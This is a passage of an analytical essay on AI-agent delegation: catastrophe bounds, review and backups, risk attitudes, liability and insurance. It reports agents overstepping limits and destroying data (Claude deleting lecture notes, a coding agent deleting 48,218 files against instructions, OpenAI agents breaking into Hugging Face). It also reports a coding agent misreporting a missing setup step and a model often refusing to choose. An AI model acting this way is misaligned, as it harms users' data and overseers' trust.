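Review and reversibility can shrink recoverable losses towards zero but, by assumption, do nothing about catastrophes. When the probability of catastrophe, p, is smaller than s, the fraction of cases counted as worst, catastrophes make up a share p/s of those cases, and each causes a loss of at least θ. The average loss in the worst cases is therefore at least pθ/s. If this exceeds the cap, the principal needs to prevent catastrophes.

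For the running example over a year of 250 jobs, θ is $1 million, p is 2.5% and s is 5%, so the bound is $500,000. A firm with a cap of $100,000 could not meet that cap with backups and reviewers. It would have to make the failures behind 80% of the risk impossible, which would lower p to 0.5%.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The total loss is a sum of separate losses, and each safeguard reduces a given loss by a fixed proportion.
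- Each extra unit of review or reversibility removes the same proportion of the recoverable loss that remains.
- Only prevention reduces irreversible losses.
- The principal uses conditional value at risk and plans for the worst of a finite list of attack scenarios.

The third assumption nearly states the conclusion. It is reasonable for checks made after the action, such as reading a log the next morning, but wrong for a reviewer who must approve a deletion before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, and say that if review can block a catastrophic action with probability q, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q. A reviewer who stopped 90% of catastrophes would lower the bound in the running example from $500,000 to $50,000, and the firm would meet its cap without any prevention.

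Imperfect review is still a weak safeguard at large volumes. In another simulation, where review can block catastrophes, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions end in catastrophe even at the highest level of review. At that rate, a company running a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes a year.

Preventing irreversible actions also limits what an agent can do, since an agent that cannot make payments cannot pay suppliers. When such an action is the purpose of the task, the principal can limit its size or postpone the decision to delegate.

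### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that postponing an irreversible decision can be valuable even to someone who is risk-neutral. Arrow and Fisher studied the development of natural areas that nobody could later restore. A principal that acts at once cannot use what it would have learned by waiting.

A year of full delegation earns the firm $100,000 if the agent is reliable and loses it $1 million if the agent is flawed. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 5%, the decision is final, and a payoff one period later is worth 90% as much as the same payoff today.

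| Choice | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 | 85.5 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0.9 × 45 | 40.5 |

The delay alone costs 4.5, while learning the truth adds 45. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the firm has more than a 10% chance of learning the truth in the meantime. An imperfect test can be enough. Suppose the firm waits for one red-team campaign, which succeeds against 90% of flawed agents and 10% of reliable ones, and delegates only if the campaign finds nothing. The value is

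0.9 × (0.95 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000) ≈ 72.

The firm has much less reason to wait if it can limit the damage. If it could stop a flawed agent after losing 50 instead of 1,000, delegating at once would be worth 92.5, more than waiting a whole period to learn whether the agent is flawed.

### Slow adoption or learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If harm appears, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. A risk-neutral planner should switch a sector only when

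yearly gain > μ × λ × η × cost of being stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which harm would appear if it is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The cost of being stuck includes the damage and the lost output of the old technology.

In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the yearly chance of being stuck with a harmful technology starts at 0.5%. After 40 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 3.3% and the yearly chance to about 0.08%. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

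If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. When the damage would exceed what a sector produces with the new technology, faster progress justifies slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and the long-run gains are so large that a short delay matters little. When the damage is smaller, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

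Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they count only part of the damage to society. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, because a sector that is safe for its owners can be dangerous for the public. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that these conclusions depend on their modelling assumptions, and the 40 to 60 years are an example, not a timetable for AI.

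One of those assumptions is that society learns about the danger at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm comes to light only through use, and that the chance of discovering it equals the share of work done with AI. Suppose the payoffs of 100 and −1,000 recur for two years, and the firm can stop after the first year but cannot recover that year's loss. If r is the chance of a flaw, full delegation is worth

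(100 − 1,100r) + 0.9 × (1 − r) × 100 = 190 − 1,190r,

which is positive if r is below about 16%. For a single year, the limit is about 9%. Trying a doubtful agent is worthwhile because the firm can keep a good one and drop a bad one, although only a firm that could survive the first year's loss should do so.

If the firm could never take the work back, partial delegation may be best. In this model, with an 8% chance of a flaw, the best share to delegate in the first year is about 58%. A smaller trial would be less likely to reveal a flaw, and a larger one would commit the firm to more losses.

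How quickly a firm should delegate depends on where it can discover flaws. If tests on a copy of its systems would expose them, the firm should run those tests before giving the agent irreversible powers. If only real work would expose them, the firm learns nothing by waiting and should begin with jobs whose failures it can repair.

### When a person should take back control

After delegating, a principal can treat an agent's small mistakes as a warning. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines whether past incidents help predict later ones. The first data set contains 163 sessions of coding agents at work, with errors such as looking for a script in the wrong place or wrongly reporting that a setup step was missing. The second contains 9,017 decisions, 270 of them failures, from a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals and constraints.

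They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

current rate = baseline rate + fading effects of past incidents.

The coding model was tested on 78 sessions not used to fit it. Adding the incident history improved the log likelihood, a standard score for probability forecasts, by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). That is an average of about 21% higher likelihood for each of the 52 incidents in those sessions. On the benchmark, the gain was 4.2 per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0).

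Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory and the error labels provisional, and they chose the larger test set after exploring earlier versions of the model. A hard task can also produce several errors without one causing the next. Most importantly for ruin, these incidents are much milder than an irrecoverable loss, so the data do not establish that small errors are a warning sign of disaster.

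The second half of the paper is about what a supervisor should do if incidents do cluster. Control of a project switches between a person, who works with AI help and decides how carefully to check it, and an agent working alone. Human control costs more but makes further incidents less likely. The supervisor weighs the quality of the project against operating costs, instability and a fee for every handover.

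Yan and colleagues trained a policy for the supervisor in a simulated environment. The scores below combine all the benefits and costs, and higher is better.

| Policy | Agent in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with incident history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without incident history | −95.0 | −97.2 |
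| Agent always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

The learned policy without incident history did worse than permanent human control. The best division of work also varied greatly with the inputs. When the agent started in control, the person's share of the time rose from 0.9% to 74% as the tendency of incidents to trigger others increased from 0.5 to 1.5 times its baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the person's share from 76% to 14%.

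These results assume that supervision works. If each incident triggers half a further incident on average, one original error leads to a total of two incidents, including itself. Checking that halves this knock-on effect lowers the total to 1.33. Yan and colleagues build the benefit of checking into their simulation, citing experiments in which outside feedback helped models repair code, but do not measure it in either data set. Two of the five authors work at Stoa, apparently an insurance business, which may have a commercial interest in models of this kind.

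The model's supervisor also controls only how likely a handover is at each moment, not exactly when it happens, so it could not stop a sudden deletion like the one at PocketOS. Yan and colleagues themselves treat permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

### What reviewers catch

A perfect review removes $100 of expected loss from each job, which justifies up to 100 minutes of work if a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. But reviewers who approve a long series of requests miss many errors.

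Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent measurement of how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests, although most of those are probably harmless.

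If reviewers in the running example caught 13.6% of failures, a review would be worth $13.60, or less than 14 minutes of their time. The small firm's annual chance of ruin would fall only from 2.5% to about 2.1%. In Nagaraj and Lee's theorem, q would be 0.136, and the assumption that review cannot stop a catastrophe would be nearly right.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, so requiring both approvals would have lowered the share of commands missed from 11% to 10.4%. The testers were not protecting their own code, and Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

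Developers who review code carefully may still approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more unread approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, but they are consistent with Anthropic's experiment.

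Supervision is also tiring. In the same survey, 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A principal should therefore not treat a long list of approvals as evidence that an agent is safe.

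Some approval requests give the reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and uninformative requests contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script does not reveal what the script will delete.

Asking users for permission less often may help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's earlier sample, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A system that asked only about such actions would make 8 requests per 1,000 actions, if it could recognise them. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the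 action.

### Backups the agent can reach

Recovery often fails as well. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agent failures. Of the cases where the outcome was clear, 40% involved harm that nobody could fully undo, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely to report serious failures, so these percentages don't apply to agent failures in general.

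A backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it. Programmers often rely on Git, which records earlier versions of a project, but Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder that an agent can erase. Git also misses files outside the project, where the harm occurred in 42% of the reported cases. In the earlier calculation, the 90% chance of restoring lost records would be far too high if one command could delete both the records and their backup. A principal should store backups where the agent cannot delete them with any credential it holds or might find, and should practise restoring them.

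Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes changes reversible by default. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept them itself. It also saves a snapshot after each command so the agent can inspect the effects and undo them.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in a separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

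The method covers only files on the user's machine. It cannot recall an email or a payment. It also cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS requires permission before the agent opens sensitive files. Its protection against unwanted changes also depends on the user reading the final list of changes before accepting it.

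## Which rule fits an individual and which fits a firm?

Backups and separate copies make many failures recoverable, but a principal still needs a rule for the losses that remain. The right rule depends on how much the principal can lose without being ruined, whether it can spread its risks, and who bears the losses it cannot absorb. An individual usually has a small buffer and only one career, one set of files and one pool of savings. A large firm can absorb many failures, and its shareholders can spread their money over hundreds of other firms.

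### Two lost sets of files

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about using AI for mundane tasks. While renumbering pages, Claude had deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

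A software developer seems to have been less fortunate. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of the developer's files in 103 seconds, based on the developer's own Reddit post, which has since disappeared. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. In the last, the agent was clearing a test environment with 614 folders that were pointers to the working files, and it followed the pointers and deleted those files. The project's Git history still listed thousands of file names but no longer held the files' contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the history unrecoverable and notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

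Both jobs were tidying up, and neither person had reason to think it put months of work at risk. Baude recovered because a copy survived. The developer's ten successful jobs were weak evidence of safety, since ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% by the exact form of the rule of three. A few news stories can show how large a loss a small personal task can cause, but they cannot establish how often such losses happen.

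### Limits for a personal agent

Some personal agents can send email and buy things. Suppose that on each errand, one saves its user $10 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the user's entire savings of $50,000, perhaps by paying a fraudster. The expected value is $10 − $5 = $5 per errand. At two errands a day, the chance of losing the savings within a year is 7%.

How bad that loss would be depends on what else the user has. Under the logarithmic rule, a retired person with nothing but the $50,000 should refuse. A younger worker may also expect future earnings. If these bring total wealth to $500,000, the same rule values an errand at about $4.73, almost its expected value. That figure is somewhat too high, because the worker cannot use future earnings to pay current bills.

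A spending limit removes most of the difference between the two users. If the agent can use only a card with $200 on it, the expected loss falls to two cents and the errand is worth about $9.98 to either user. The limit must cover the agent's total spending, not each purchase. Within the limit, both users can follow expected value without considering how cautious they are.

| Task | What a failure could cost | Suitable rule |
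|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, drafting a reply | A few minutes | Expected value |
| Buying groceries, booking a train | The price, sometimes refundable | Expected value below a total spending limit |
| Reorganising files | Years of work, if there is no other copy | Expected value on a copy; otherwise keep the task |
| Writing to an employer, a client or a court | A job or a legal right | Let the agent draft but not send |
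| Moving savings, signing a lease | Most of what the person owns | Give no access |

Many people already want this kind of arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked adults about 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. Participants who expected to save money favoured more automation, and those who feared losing personal fulfilment favoured less. In written answers, they preferred to let AI do much of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. However, a right to approve protects users only if they notice the dangerous request, whereas a limit that the bank enforces works even when they are tired. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers did not refuse the dangerous request.

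### Whose attitude to risk should the agent follow?

Limits leave many smaller choices to the agent. Suppose two people both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one, and each has a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One tries the fashionable restaurant and the other books the dull one. An assistant that knows their tastes and the odds still cannot choose for them without knowing how they feel about risk.

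*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two kinds of agent. A proxy represents its user and copies their attitude to risk. The maker of an off-the-shelf tool sets or narrowly limits the tool's attitude to risk, although users may be able to choose among several tools. Pension savers already choose among portfolios in this way. In one broker's illustration for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%.

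Which kind is better depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. A financial adviser might secretly gamble a cautious client's savings and win. If the client was cautious only to protect the money, the client has lost nothing. If the client objects to the gamble itself, the adviser has acted against the client's wishes whatever the result, and this view favours a proxy.

Most people are cautious in experiments. In a well-known series of lottery choices that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were risk-neutral and 6% to 15% sought risk. In an experiment where the prizes sometimes exceeded a month's income, farmers in India became more cautious as the stakes rose. An agent that maximised expected money would therefore take some risks that most of its users would refuse.

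One user's attitude is much harder to measure well enough to copy. The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and answers about hypothetical gambles predict real choices poorly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares agents that learn from a person's past choices with agents that follow the person's written instructions, and warns that people may be unable to state their preferences fully. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that general questions about caution are more reliable than detailed gambles. On balance they favour the tool, but they suggest sorting users into a few broad classes and then adjusting the agent separately for each area, so that boldness about flights does not carry over to investments.

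### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory explains caution by the shape of the utility function. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no utility function for money can explain.

| First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | C: an 11% chance of $1 million |
| B: an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million | D: a 10% chance of $5 million |

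Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, the person decides whether to trade an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The first choice only adds an 89% chance of $1 million to each option, so this pattern of preferences violates the independence axiom.

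Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, permits this pattern. It values a gamble with two outcomes at

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious and values the gamble at the average of the worse of two independent plays. For a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, the expected value is $50, but the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25. Someone who combines this r with square-root utility for winnings would choose A and D.

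For one job in the running example, with outcomes counted in money, the risk-weighted value is

−$999,800 + 0.9999² × $1,000,000 ≈ $0.01.

Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare failure, so the break-even failure rate falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. Because the agent actually fails at that rate, the job loses practically all of its $100 value.

Repeating the job many times restores most of its value. If a very large company treats a million independent jobs as one gamble, each is worth about $94 at the same r, since even the worse of two such series would be close to the average. For a firm that considers 250 jobs together, each is worth only about $2.40. Two principals with the same attitude to risk can therefore disagree about a job because one has far more jobs to spread the risk over.

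Buchak uses squaring as a working example, not as a measurement of people's attitudes to risk. The function also ignores wealth. If both firms measure utility in dollars, the firm worth $500,000 and the firm worth $2 million will make the same choices about the same jobs. To represent ruin, a principal still needs a curved utility function or a separate cap.

### What the agent's maker owes its users

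A maker that sets how cautious an agent is also takes on some responsibility for the results. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the maker has a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It would be negligent to release an agent without testing how it behaves under risk, and reckless to ignore a known, unreasonable risk. They also want makers to publish track records. For AI travel agents with different levels of caution, these might include the share of flights missed and the average time spent waiting in airports.

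When a maker does not know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a shared car do not work. The driver should ask the passengers before setting off without working belts, but can have the belts repaired and arrive late without asking, even if the passengers would all have preferred to take the risk.

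Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this ignores missed gains. A planner who is more cautious than the client deprives the client of a chance at higher returns, and the client can reasonably complain about that too. The objection is strong for ordinary investments but weaker for irreversible actions, because a user who finds an agent too cautious can loosen its limits later, while a user whose savings are gone cannot undo the loss. A maker can therefore start with tight limits on irreversible actions and a more neutral attitude to risk elsewhere.

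The maker should not shift responsibility to users who have no realistic chance to act. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged only the test driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this that a last-second request for approval may reduce a maker's legal liability without giving the user real control.

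### How cautious are current models?

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found large differences between models, with some more cautious than people and others strongly risk-seeking. The newest models are mostly closer to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure number of tokens, which they varied to find where each model switched. On their scale, a neutral model switches at about 9.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more neutral because they more often calculate the expected value.

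The models were less risk-neutral when the sums were large. As the average value of the gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash applied for risk grew from about 5% to 15%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it grew from zero to about 8%. A principal that tests an agent with a small budget may therefore find the agent more risk-averse once it controls a large one.

Five of the nine models were also more cautious when a person would benefit than when they themselves would. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. In more realistic scenarios most models stayed close to neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in 6 of 13. When asked to invest teachers' pensions, it sometimes preferred the fund with a guaranteed return, on the essentially safety-first argument that the pension promises were fixed and a shortfall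 would be hard to repair. The later Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six older models with 100 people on drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Five of the models ranked in nearly the same order of boldness on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious on the other two. The models' risk attitudes also covered a narrower range than the people's, so users with very different attitudes to risk may get fairly similar agents unless someone adjusts them.

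*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's risk attitude can be adjusted. The wording of a task can also affect the model's choices. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models were cautious and very consistent when a scenario stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank, for falling below a threshold. When the consequences were vague, small changes in wording shifted the choice. A principal with a small buffer should therefore tell the agent which loss would be ruinous.

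None of this can replace a limit on access. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only fifty-fifty gambles, so their results do not show how a model treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. A model's attitude to risk also matters only for the risks it recognises. The agent that deleted 48,218 files appears to have mistaken pointers for ordinary folders, and a more cautious attitude would not have corrected that mistake.

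### Who gains and who loses in a firm?

Shareholders who own small parts of many firms want each firm to come close to maximising expected value, because a loss at one is usually offset by gains at others. But under limited liability they can lose only what they have invested, so they do not bear the whole of a larger loss.

For the firm worth $500,000, a failure costs $1 million but the owners lose only the first half. Their expected gain from one job is

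0.9999 × $200 − 0.0001 × $500,000 ≈ $150.

Of the original $100 expected loss, the firm bears $50 and its creditors or the people harmed bear the other $50. The less wealth the firm has, the larger the share of the loss that others bear.

| Firm's wealth | Owners' expected gain per job | Expected loss to others | Failure rate at which owners break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $190 | $90 | about 1 in 500 |
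| $500,000 | $150 | $50 | about 1 in 2,500 |
| $1 million or more | $100 | none from one failure | 1 in 5,000 |

Limited liability doesn't change the decision at the agent's stated failure rate, because delegation is worthwhile on expected value either way. It matters if the agent fails more often. At a failure rate of 1 in 3,000, each job has a total expected loss of about $133, but the owners of the $500,000 firm still expect to gain $33. They can do better still by taking money out of the firm before a failure. The firm's future profits and any personal guarantees to a lender give the owners more to lose, which makes delegation less attractive to them.

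Suppose an investor owns shares in 1,000 firms like this, each of which delegates 250 jobs a year. About 25 of the firms go bankrupt each year. The bankruptcies cost shareholders $12.5 million, while the other firms save nearly $49 million. Creditors and harmed customers lose about $12 million more and receive none of the savings. An investor who also owns the firms' debt, or shares in their customers, bears some of that loss and has reason to want the firms to be more careful.

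Managers and staff cannot spread their jobs over 1,000 firms as shareholders can spread their investments. Suppose a manager would lose $75,000 in pay while looking for new work. A 2.5% chance of bankruptcy then costs the manager an expected $1,875 a year. A bonus of 2% of the firm's savings would pay $1,000, so the manager would prefer not to delegate, even though diversified shareholders would gain. A bonus of 10% would pay $5,000 and make the manager favour delegating. If the bonus is paid each year, a manager can collect it for years before the failure. Holding part of it back for several years would bring the manager's interests closer to those of the people who bear the loss.

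A shopkeeper with everything invested in one shop is in the same position as an individual, because bankruptcy is a personal disaster even if the law protects the family home. The right rule depends on how heavily each person relies on the one firm for wealth and income, whatever its legal form.

### Liability rules

A firm that owes damages for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Courts have already held firms to what their AI systems told customers. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a case in which a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund its chatbot had wrongly promised.

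Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. This works if the firm can pay, but a firm worth $500,000 treats a $1 million loss as a $500,000 loss, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose one job in 10,000 causes a $1 million loss to outsiders, and an automated check costing $48 a job would stop 90% of these failures. The check is worthwhile because it removes $90 of expected loss per job, but it saves the owners only $45, so they do without it.

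A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can do better here. If a court would treat the check as reasonable care, running it frees the owners from all liability, even for the failures it misses. The check then saves them the full $50, so they run it. But victims of the remaining failures receive nothing, and courts have little experience of what reasonable care with an AI agent involves.

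Makers may also be liable. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective software and the destruction of personal data, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so it might not help a professor who lost lecture notes.

### Who would buy insurance?

Insurance can turn a rare ruinous loss into a small regular cost. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $1 million for $130 a job, which is the expected loss of $100 plus $30 for its costs and profit. An insured job then brings a guaranteed gain of $70.

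- The firm worth $2 million should buy the policy if it follows the logarithmic rule, because the uninsured job is worth only $61 to it.
- The very large company should not. It values the uninsured job at almost $100 and can pay for its own failures.
- The firm worth $500,000 should buy it if the firm counts the whole loss, since the logarithmic rule forbids the job without insurance. But its owners expect $150 without insurance and $70 with it, so they may refuse.

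The third firm's creditors and customers need the protection of insurance most. They can insist on it as a condition of doing business, or a legislature can require it, as many do for drivers. Full cover gives the firm less reason to be careful, so insurers usually leave part of each loss with the firm or charge less for safer arrangements, such as backups that the agent cannot reach.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A firm should therefore check whether its policies cover an agent's mistakes.

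Others sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not pay in the running example, because the agent fails as often as expected.

### When many firms use the same model

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not bear 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

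Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 firms with 250 jobs each. It collects $32.5 million in premiums and expects to pay $25 million in claims. If failures are independent, claims exceed premiums in about 7% of years, usually by a few million dollars. Now suppose a hidden flaw in a shared model has a 2.5% chance each year of causing one failure at every firm, and nothing else causes failures. Expected claims are still $25 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in any year the flaw causes failures. It would need about $970 million in reserve, and the cost of holding that money would raise the premium.

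The diversified investor loses protection for the same reason. Owning 1,000 firms that depend on one flawed model is little safer than owning one. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this for groups of agents that share a model. The shared flaw sets a minimum average loss in the worst cases, which adding agents does not lower. They also argue that a popular model attracts attackers, because the potential gain grows with the number of users while the cost of finding a flaw may stay the same.

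If half the 1,000 firms switched to a second model with an equally likely but unrelated flaw, the chance that all of them fail in one year would drop from 2.5% to about 0.06%. The chance that at least half fail would rise to about 4.9%, and the expected number of failures would not change. Using different models therefore protects the insurer and the economy against the largest losses without making the average firm safer.

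That is one reason firms may not diversify enough on their own. Another is that an agent under attack can pass the problem on to other firms' agents. If a precaution costs a firm $30,000 a year and prevents $20,000 of its own expected losses and $40,000 of other firms', the firm will not pay for it, although the total benefit is twice the cost. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before a failure occurs, but they do not establish how much dependence is too much.

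### A decision matrix from current practice

Managers often use simpler tools than these calculations. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* proposes a matrix based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity (how far the data leave the answer open) and risk (the impact of a wrong decision and how hard it is to reverse).

| | Low risk | High risk |
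|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, while a person watches for patterns | Consequential: set guardrails, and have people handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let people experiment with AI | Strategic: people lead, with AI in support |

The main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents in use in early 2026. Choosing the audience for a marketing campaign is routine there, and an agent has cut the time this takes by 60%. Upgrading a customer's plan is consequential. Managing power use across the network is strategic, so 15 agents analyse the data but people make the decision. One NZ introduces agents to small groups of customers first and gives each agent a named owner who is accountable for its results.

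The matrix is quick to use and makes managers discuss the consequences of an error before they automate. But it includes no probabilities, so an agent that fails once in 100 jobs falls in the same cell as one that fails once in a million. It also omits the firm's buffer, so a manager has to judge separately whether a loss would be ruinous.

Sorting decisions one at a time also hides the effect of volume. One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price. An agent that quoted five million prices a year and made one mistake per million would almost certainly break that rule within a year. The company could come closer to keeping the rule if ordinary software supplied every price. MIT CISR likewise offers no way to count failures that several agents share.

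The matrix also classifies decisions without considering what the agent can access. Renumbering pages is very routine, so a manager using the matrix would automate it, even if the agent could also delete a year of lecture notes.

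## Which rule fits an AI developer?

When work delegated to AI causes a large loss, a small firm may leave part of it to its creditors and customers, but an AI developer could leave almost all of the worst losses to people who have no dealings with it. Developers increasingly delegate research on their next models to their current ones. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that researchers use to write software and automate engineering. A flawed model could pass its flaws to its successors or speed up research beyond what people can check.

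In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that more capable agents with similar flaws could cause catastrophic damage.

### Losses that nobody can repay

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a step that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. The expected loss is

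0.0001 × 340 million × $10 million = $340 billion.

The owners' expected loss on their shares is only $100 million. The executives who make the decision would die too, but for ten executives that adds $10,000 to the expected loss. A step that earns the company $1 billion is therefore very profitable, even though it is terrible for the country. Limited liability creates the same kind of gap at a small firm, but here the country's expected loss is 3,400 times the shareholders'.

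The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, or accept in extra wages for dangerous work. By that measure, $1,000 per person would be fair payment for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. A developer could in principle pay everyone in advance, but nobody would be left to compensate after the event. The public also hasn't chosen this risk, unlike a worker who takes a dangerous job for higher wages.

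Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single objector could stop any airline or power station. Societies usually decide collectively instead, through elected government. Amodei accepts that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. Even a cautious developer skips this collective decision if it relies only on its own attitude to risk.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

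In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023 working paper; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones calculates how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He imagines a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally and decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI.

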